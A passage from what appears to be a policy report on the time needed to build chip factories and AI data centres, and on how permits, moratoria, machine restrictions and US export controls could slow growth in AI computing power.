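This tuning is slow because each full test takes as long as making a chip. An advanced wafer, a silicon disc that carries many chips, usually spends three to four months in the factory while machines add and etch away layers. Cutting, packaging and testing the chips adds several weeks. If a wafer takes 100 days and engineers need three full rounds of adjustment, each based on the results of the last, the rounds take 300 days. Engineers save time by measuring wafers partway through and by testing short sequences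 of steps separately, but some faults show up only in a finished chip.

Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting for a free machine. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one machine and jobs arriving at random, a step that takes *s* hours of work takes an average of *s*/(1 − *u*) hours including the wait, where *u* is the share of the time the machine is busy. One hour of work therefore takes ten hours at 90% use and 3.3 hours at 70%. Lowering use from 90% to 70% would require 29% more machines for the same output. Real factories smooth the flow of wafers and share work among several machines, so they would gain less. But chipmakers let urgent batches jump the queue, and those batches finish much sooner. Part of the three to four months is therefore organisational delay, which chipmakers accept because idle machines are expensive.

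### What the differences between countries show

VerWey compared about 635 factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production started 682 days after construction began. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas, where most of the factories were in the United States.

The five-month gap between Japan and the Americas is counted from the start of construction, so it leaves out time spent getting permits that a company needs before it can break ground. VerWey partly blames permits for the gap, and those that hold up work partway through could have contributed, but American construction was slower mostly for other reasons.

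The trend over time also suggests that the law isn't the main cause. In the 1990s, American factories took 665 days to build, not much longer than Taiwan's 610. In the 2010s, they took 918 days and Taiwan's took 642. The main federal law on environmental review dates from 1970, so it was already in force when American builders were fast. But they came to build less often. The United States started 55 new factories in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while Taiwan built 27 in each decade. Builders may get slower at a job they rarely do, though these figures can't prove that.

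Average construction times may understate how far the United States lagged behind Taiwan, because they don't account for factory size. Taiwan's four largest projects, each able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 731 days on average, almost exactly as long as the average factory in the Americas. The United States built no factories of that size on new sites.

Exyte reports a wider gap. It says a factory takes 19 months in Taiwan and can take twice as long, or 38 months, in the United States. Its count starts earlier than VerWey's, because it includes permits and design, and ends earlier, when the builder hands over the factory, usually well before the first saleable chip. Exyte attributes the American delay to complicated regulation and a less experienced workforce, but doesn't say how much of the extra 19 months each causes.

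Building a chip factory also depends on suppliers. VerWey describes how makers of specialty gases and chemicals cluster around TSMC's factories in Taiwan. One Taiwanese gas supplier estimated that an American plant would cost it five or six times as much as one at home. Taiwan also has lighter rules, and its government gives companies practical help. When Micron, an American memory-chip company, planned a factory there, the government helped it get land, coordinated the underground pipes and organised job fairs. A country can shorten a policy delay considerably by staffing the office that issues the permits. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* reports that in 2022 local officials in Malta, New York, were still processing permits for GlobalFoundries' large plant there from a makeshift trailer.

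If Congress waived every rule, an American project might save the 6 to 18 months it now spends on permits, unless something else was delaying it at the same time. If it also had unlimited money, the company could hire Taiwan's best construction crews and pay suppliers to set up next door. Taiwan averages 19 months from design to handover even with its own permits and budgets, so the physical minimum is probably shorter. After handover, the company has to install and tune the machines, and the minimum time for that depends on how many rounds of testing a new line needs.

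AI might lower that floor. Exyte already builds a digital model of a factory before construction to find problems early, and it expects robots to ease the shortage of workers. Faster construction would speed up the chip production loop, in which AI helps build the factories that make more chips for AI. But Exyte doesn't estimate how many months its method saves.

### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix gives a good record of how schedules change, because the company has announced one plant after another there since 2020.

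| Plant | Announced | Earlier dates for production | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 2020 | 2024, then first half of 2025 | high-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | December 2022 | 2026, then 2028 | volume production due in second half of 2027 |
| Third | April 2024 | end of the decade | volume production still due by end of the decade |
| Fourth | by January 2026 | none | site preparation began by July 2026 |
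| Fifth | by December 2026 | none | ground broken on 4 December, no production date |

TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. In 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025, saying that too few local workers knew how to install chipmaking machines, and sent technicians from Taiwan. The plant was running by the end of 2024, ahead of the revised date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). This delay was organisational, because the company could fix the shortage by flying in experienced people.

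The second plant's schedule has moved much more. TSMC (2022) said it had started construction and expected production in 2026. When the US government made its final subsidy award, the date was 2028, according to NIST, which administered the subsidy. It's now the second half of 2027. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC finished the building in 2025 but planned to start moving in machines only in the fourth quarter of 2026. So the building probably stood without its machines for at least most of a year. A shortage of machines may explain some of that gap, but TSMC moved the start date up from 2028 because of customers' demand, which suggests that it had been in no great hurry before.

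TSMC plans to build faster in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that a new factory there should start production in the first half of 2028, some 15 to 20 months later. TSMC may have prepared the site before the news came out, so construction could take longer than that. It will still be hard to build Arizona's fifth plant as quickly.

Newcomers will probably be slower than either. Elon Musk plans a huge chip complex in Texas called Terafab, and a veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects it to take five to ten years. Musk has the money, but a new chipmaker also needs the skills that TSMC's engineers carry from one factory to the next, and hiring can supply only some of those skills.

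### What happened when governments relaxed the rules

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise American chip factories, but the subsidies also created a new delay, because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund. Chipmakers were used to state and local permits but not to this review, and CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* reports fears that it could hold up projects for more than two years.

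Full environmental impact statements took an average of 4.5 years in a government survey of 1,276 of them. That average covers federal projects of every kind, and many projects need only a shorter assessment, so it doesn't show how long a chip factory would have been delayed.

In August 2022 Congress made chip factories eligible for a fast-track scheme that gives each project a published review timetable. In October 2024 the Building Chips in America Act exempted many subsidised factories from NEPA review altogether. A project qualified if construction began before the end of 2024, if it received only loans or loan guarantees, or if the subsidy was no more than a tenth of the project's cost. Exempted factories still need air and water permits and must follow state and local rules.

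The exemption came too late to have much effect on TSMC's first two plants in Arizona. By then, the first was within about three months of volume production, and the second had been under construction for nearly two years. TSMC had expected the project to go through NEPA review, but started building without waiting for the subsidy. When a review runs alongside construction, abolishing it reduces paperwork and perhaps legal risk, but doesn't necessarily save time. For later plants, the exemption mostly removed a delay that the subsidy had introduced.

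A flexible air permit in Oregon is better evidence that relaxed rules can save time. It let Intel make 150 to 200 changes to its equipment and processes without a new approval for each, as long as total emissions stayed under an agreed limit. By Intel's own account, this saved hundreds of business days, though the factory didn't necessarily open that much earlier, since many of the approvals could have run at the same time. But the permit saved time without raising the limit on pollution.

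TSMC's fourth plant in Arizona suggests that permits can be quick at a site where officials already know the company. TSMC was applying for a permit in January 2026 and had begun preparing the ground by July. Preparing the ground may require fewer approvals than building on it, so the whole process may take longer than six months.

### Slowing permits on purpose

If the US government added a year to the permit process for every new chip factory from January 2027, the rule wouldn't affect the number of chips in the world until 2029 or 2030. That is when a plant due to break ground that January would otherwise have been ready. If a new generation of AI models arrives every three months, eight generations would pass before the rule reduced the supply of chips.

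The existing factories would also keep working. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025 to the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100s, so chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. If output had then stayed at that level, with no new factories or better designs, the stock would still have grown to 33 million after one year and tripled to 60 million after three. A permit delay would slow growth far less than such a freeze, because factories already under construction would still open.

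Chipmakers have other ways to raise output. TSMC is converting machines from an older generation of chips to the 3-nanometre generation, which AI developers want, and is trying to get more wafers from each of its factories. A chipmaker that expected the rule could also apply for permits early and build shells, which can stand empty until they are needed, as the second Arizona plant shows.

The rule would push other projects abroad. TSMC is adding 3-nanometre production in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and could change how much it adds in each place. Intel's representatives said that without the flexible permit in Oregon, the company would probably have taken its investment to another state, or to Ireland or Israel. GlobalFoundries expanded in Singapore instead of New York. Taiwan's government could slow the supply of chips much more than Washington could, because Taiwan has most of the world's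 advanced chip factories, but doing so would damage the island's most important industry.

One advantage of using permits to slow the building of chip factories is that an inspector or a satellite can easily see whether construction has begun.

But regulators can't use a factory permit to separate the chips that will train dangerous models from the chips that will go into phones and cars. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and smartphones 26%. In a shortage, AI companies could probably outbid most other customers, so carmakers and phone makers might lose their chips first, and AI research might lose very few.

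### The machine makers as a control point

A government could slow chip production more effectively by restricting chipmaking machines than by restricting factories. A chipmaker can build in Japan instead of Arizona, but it needs ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines in either place. ASML depends on a few specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss in Germany, which makes the mirrors. Governments already use this dependence to restrict particular countries through export bans. To slow production generally, they would need to limit deliveries to all chipmakers, including TSMC.

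Halting ASML's deliveries would also reduce chip output sooner than a permit rule. TSMC planned roughly a year between the arrival of the first machines at its second Arizona plant and volume production there. If ASML had stopped deliveries just before those machines arrived, the shortfall in chips would have begun in late 2027. A permit rule announced the same day would not have affected that plant, and spare shells would not help a company that had no machines to put in them.

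A year is still slow compared with a cap on research compute, which can take effect within days. Machines already in factories would keep producing chips, and TSMC could still convert older lines. A government could also stop repairs and spare parts for those machines, which need regular servicing by ASML's engineers. Output might then fall within months, but so would the supply of every other advanced chip, including those in hospital equipment and bank servers.

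Only a few governments would need to agree to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, though the most important ones would give up a lot. ASML is the Netherlands' most valuable company, and the Dutch government would have to limit what it sells to friendly countries as well as to China. American and Japanese firms dominate several other kinds of chipmaking machine, so their governments could also block most new factories. The restrictions would give China a stronger reason to finish developing its own machines. ASML and its partners took about two decades to make extreme-ultraviolet printing work in a factory, but they had no help from AI, which might let China do it faster.

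## Data centres and their electricity supply

AI chips can't be used for research until they are installed in a building that can power and cool them. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but that excludes the time developers spend securing land, power and permits before construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, put the time from buying the land to delivering the data centre at more than four years in some cases. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data-centre capacity.

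### Where the time goes

The table gives figures for 2025 and 2026. Many of the steps overlap.

| Step | Time | Cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | no typical length | local decisions |
| Building, including fitting out | 12 to 18 months | construction |
| Chips | four months or more to make | manufacturing |
| Transformers | up to five years | manufacturing backlog |
| Large gas turbines | up to seven years | manufacturing backlog |
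| Grid connection | up to seven years in Northern Virginia | official queue, then construction |
| Air permit | six days to about six months, or years for a major polluter | official review |

The construction figure comes from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The fastest large project that the research firm Cleanview has measured took 12 months. In that time Crusoe, a developer working for OpenAI, put up the first two buildings of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with crews working around the clock. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the next two buildings, begun in March 2025, were still not running 15 months later. Once the roof is finished, Epoch AI allows another 150 days for builders to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network.

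Transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming power, took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take five years. That figure is from SoftwareSeni's *Why US AI Data Centre Delays and Cancellations Persist Despite Record Investment*, a software company's blog, so it deserves some caution. The turbine backlog is better documented. Cleanview reports that the three largest makers of the efficient turbines used in power stations lost money when an earlier gas boom collapsed, and chose not to expand much this time. The developer Crusoe avoided this backlog by buying turbines derived from aircraft engines, but other developers did the same and the wait for those turbines grew too.

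For a single company, these backlogs are organisational delays, because enough money buys an earlier place in the queue. But a company that moves up pushes another back. Even if every developer had unlimited money, the industry would still have to wait for manufacturers to build more production lines.

Speculative requests lengthen the queue for grid connections. By April 2026, developers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads, mostly data centres. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of data-centre requests to be phantom projects, filed by developers who may have no financing or equipment. Texas then began to require proof that the developer controls the site, a study fee of at least $100,000 and a commitment to cut power use when the grid is short. Speculative requests slowed,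 so repealing those rules could make the queue longer. Even with a shorter queue, new lines and substations would still take time to build.

The time it takes to get an air permit varies most. Texas approved a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene in six days. In New Jersey, the developer of a site for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get a permit for its engines. If the site can't qualify as a minor polluter, it faces a review lasting years.

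Avoiding the grid doesn't always save time. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), 59 planned data centres, totalling about 90 gigawatts, are designed to generate power on site. Yet Amazon's grid-powered campus for Anthropic in Indiana, begun at around the same time as Abilene, passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much. Abilene also lost power or cooling for days at a time in its first winter.

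### Colossus

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. A report by the investment firm BOND quotes xAI's account that the work took 122 days, after others had told the company to expect 24 months. The physical floor for a site of that kind can't be higher than 122 days, since somebody has done it. A new site would need longer because xAI started with walls and a roof.

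xAI also started without waiting for the grid. It brought in mobile gas turbines soon after announcing the project in June 2024, and in August the county health department had no permits for them on file. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives the dates. The centre's lawyers represent the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against xAI, so its account is partisan, but it includes aerial photographs. Those from April 2025 showed 35 turbines. The city's mayor said 15 were running, and thermal images taken soon afterwards showed more than 30. In June the NAACP threatened to sue, and xAI removed the turbines for which it had not sought a permit. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July, about a year after the first turbines arrived.

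xAI put the chips for Colossus 2 in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The attraction, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), was that Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year. The state regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines qualified because they sat on trailers and would be temporary. By April 2026 there were at least 27 turbines, able to generate 495 megawatts, and by mid-May there were 57, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

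The federal Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that even portable turbines need permits. Five days later xAI applied to run 41 turbines at Southaven, and Mississippi approved the application in 55 days. Wittenberg (2026) notes in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week before the approval. The NAACP sued in April over the turbines already running without permits, and in May asked the court to shut them down.

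The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, report that the head of the environmental agency backed the request, six months after his agency had said such turbines need permits. In October, xAI told an appeals court that the American military was using its Grok model to choose targets in a war, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The trial judge refused to dismiss the case. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the judge found on 30 October that the plant is not an exempt mobile source and that the state's assurance to xAI does not bind the court.

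That ruling didn't shut off any turbines. xAI expects to finish its permanent power plant in early 2027, so it may no longer need the temporary turbines by the time the court decides whether they were legal. The penalties are also unlikely to deter anyone. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for one continuous violation. Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 is worth up to $15 billion a year, so $45 million is roughly one day's rent. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be $1.2 billion, a substantial sum but still less than the value of keeping the chips running.

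The permit requirement therefore delayed xAI very little. This is weak evidence about how well a delay imposed for safety would work, because the state and federal governments both wanted the data centre to run. A government that had imposed the delay for safety would presumably try harder to enforce it.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a 2.45-gigawatt campus for OpenAI, shows that permits can delay a rich developer. The plan was to power it with two separate gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which a plant counts as a major polluter. State officials calculated that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They also received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026.

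In April, Oracle dropped the turbines and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the site had no pipeline. In March, the state's land office had refused to let one cross its land. Federal staff then objected that the pipeline company lacked a required sign-off on historic sites, environmental groups joined the case, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

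If they are right, the delay is around two years, far longer than xAI's. Spending more didn't remove it because the pipeline had no other viable route, whereas xAI could bring its turbines to the site by road.

Few data centre projects are cancelled at an advanced stage. Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development* cites a count of $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025, and Google withdrew a proposal in Indiana that year after residents objected. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that nearly all such losses are proposals with no equipment ordered and no grid agreement. Over six months of these headlines, they changed by only about 1% their forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026. They have a commercial interest in defending their forecasts, but they are right to distinguish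 cancelled proposals from cancelled construction.

### The moratoria of 2026

By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. That month, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction. Voters favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

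The pauses differ a good deal:

| Place | Measure | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135-day pause | passed in October, after an 18-month version tied 6–6 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | halt to rezoning and building permits | extended to June 2027 |
| Boise, Idaho | halt to "mega data centers" | adopted in November, with no applications pending |
| New York | halt to some state permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | in force since July |
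| Oregon | halt to new requests for state land, then a request to pause environmental permits | land pause runs to July 2027 |
| Maine | statewide ban | vetoed in April |
| Virginia | three-year statewide pause | proposed in October |

New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul expects it to last about a year, until officials finish studying the effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The order exempts data centres used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) adds that it does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no state environmental approval can go ahead. The legislature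 had voted in June for a one-year pause on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026) reports that a bill with stringent rules was on its way to the governor in December.

Officials have justified these measures mainly by citing electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. The Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, for example, says the aim is to keep data centres from shifting costs onto residents. Concerns about AI itself have featured more in national politics. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a federal moratorium, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with the technology.

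The early moratoria stopped almost nothing. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the four Indiana counties with bans had no data centres, and that all of Maine had less than five megawatts planned. New York's moratorium could affect more. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that projects totalling more than 12 gigawatts were seeking grid connections there, though some are not data centres and many may be speculative. Local officials quoted in OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) expected Governor Tina Kotek's push to have little effect in eastern Oregon, one of Amazon's biggest hubs. They said so before Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits as well, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls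 a de facto moratorium.

A halt in Texas could have a wider effect than any of these. McGuireWoods reports that the state stopped new grid connections for data centres until it had audited ERCOT's queue. Such a halt can hold up even a finished building, whereas a freeze on building permits affects only projects that haven't started.

### A moratorium as a safety brake

If Congress banned new data-centre construction from January 2027 but let builders finish the sites they had begun, those sites would keep opening until about the middle of 2028. Companies would also keep every chip they already had.

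Companies could also put better chips in existing data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Those rates imply that the record-holding sites get about 40% more computing from each megawatt every year. A company that steadily replaced its chips might therefore keep increasing its computing capacity by roughly 40% a year under a complete freeze on power. The world's stock of chips is growing much faster, at 2.6-fold a year, so a national freeze would eventually matter a great deal.

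A freeze on data centre construction may be most useful as support for a percentage cap on research compute, because such a cap allows more research compute as a company's stock of chips grows. By Gan's formula, a 15% cap would cause a delay of about nine months, or about 19 months if the stock stopped growing. A freeze would prevent part of that growth, but only after the sites already under construction had opened.

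A moratorium on its own leaves companies to choose which work to cut back. If a company expected 200 units of compute next year, split evenly between research and customers, and got only 140, it could keep 100 for research and leave customers with 40. Most companies would probably share out the shortage because losing that revenue would hurt, but one that believed it was close to automating its research might accept the loss. Hospitals and small businesses would then pay more for AI while the research that worried the government continued.

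Developers can also move to the next county if a city bans data centres, or to the next state if a state does. Colossus 2 already has its chips in Tennessee and takes its power from Mississippi. Training is particularly easy to relocate because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. A national ban would push projects abroad, where Chinese companies already rent chips that they cannot import. Moving would take time, since a developer would still need land, a grid connection and the same scarce turbines. Unless New York counts neighbouring sites together, a developer could avoid its size threshold by building two sites of 49 megawatts each, much as Project Jupiter's planners split one power supply into two plants.

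Supporters can reply that large data centres are at least hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. The group now tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Outsiders can even spot optimistic construction schedules. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that images of a ten-building campus in Texas, due in late 2026, showed only one building under way in April. The companies involved insisted they were on schedule.

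This is an advantage over a waiting period or a research cap, which an inspector can check only from inside the company. But the other 56% of compute is harder to count, and satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Seeing a violation also doesn't end it. Photographs showed what xAI was doing in Memphis in April 2025, and a year later the company was running unpermitted turbines a few miles away.

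A moratorium adopted for local reasons may also end at the wrong time. New York's pause lasts until officials finish their environmental study. If they conclude that developers can pay for new power lines and use less water, construction can resume, regardless of how dangerous AI models have become by then.

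## Export controls on AI chips

US export controls are the largest attempt to slow another country's AI development by law. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and related rules cover many of the machines that make such chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models. Although the controls are meant to preserve an American advantage rather than make AI safer, they provide four years of evidence about withholding computing power from developers who badly want it.

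### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. It also regulates many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS normally refuses a licence under a "presumption of denial", but a seller who meets certain conditions has a real chance of getting one under case-by-case review.

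BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Nvidia's newer B300 can do 13,500 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 54,000.

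In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications to export some chips from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. The Federal Register notice limits this change to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits, and the B300 exceeds both. Among other conditions, the seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

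Other rules restrict what China needs to make its own chips. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines. Since December 2024, the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in a leading AI chip.

The table shows how often the policy has changed direction.

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
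| October 2022 | licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | tighter |
| October 2023 | more chips and machines, and soon afterwards Chinese-owned companies abroad | tighter |
| December 2024 | controls on high-bandwidth memory | tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | little, since BIS announced in May that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip | tighter until July, when the government relented |
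| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, covering firms that blacklisted companies own | tighter until November, when BIS suspended it for a year |
| January 2026 | case-by-case review for the H200 | looser |
| November 2026 | licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | tighter |

In 2025 the US government adopted three restrictions and abandoned or suspended each within about four months. Two of these reversals were part of a trade dispute over rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China suspended its export controls on rare earths in exchange for the US suspending the Affiliates Rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar reason for letting Nvidia sell to China again.

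### Stockpiles, weaker chips, smuggling and rental

To prepare for the December 2024 memory controls, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks. Epoch AI considers this enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, by which time it would have softened the effect of the controls for about two years.

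Nvidia also got around the controls by designing chips that stayed within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 ban. IFP calculated that a Blackwell chip, from the generation after the H200, would still have 12 to 17 times the computing power of an H20 if Nvidia cut its performance by 30–50%.

Smugglers bring banned chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute.

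Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese market by the amount each one probably sold. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. In the first method, if every allegation were accurate, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators had caught 80% of the smuggling and three million if they had caught 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, and it discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated.

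Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators look into whether chips were illegally rerouted.

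Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. For four years the controls mostly concerned where a chip was and who owned it, so a Chinese developer could legally use Nvidia chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre that belonged to somebody else. The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 drew attention to this gap. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

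### The rule of 19 November

BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, counted across data centres that work together as one. The rule also applies when a data centre starts renting to Chinese customers after it has received its chips.

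Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is strongest against owners who want to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

A Chinese developer could still try to rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training a leading model, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. But 700 chips would be enough for many experiments, since Josephson estimated that dozens or hundreds of H100s can reveal most important advances in algorithms. The rule may therefore slow large training runs more than the search for better algorithms.

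Lawyers are already disputing parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that BIS had written the text.

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarises them:

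- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines to China, and would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines there. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules.

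A law would be harder to bargain away than a BIS rule, because Congress would have to vote to change it. When the bills first entered the defence package in July, China called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How far China has fallen behind

Export controls have most clearly affected China's hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and much of it depends on earlier purchases and smuggling. Only about 240,000 of the Ascends use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei's newest chip is about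 half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In spring 2026, NIST, which tests AI models for the US government, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

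Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap, but the evidence is limited. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, but coding websites is a small part of what a frontier model does. NIST based its preliminary estimate of K3's hacking ability on one set of 41 tasks. Public rankings also leave out American companies' unreleased models, so they probably understate the American lead.

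If AI progress speeds up, a constant gap in months becomes a larger gap in ability. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by four months, or eight points on the Epoch index, since January 2026. Many of the downloadable models are Chinese, though the comparison isn't strictly between countries. If progress were twice as fast, a four-month gap would equal 16 points.

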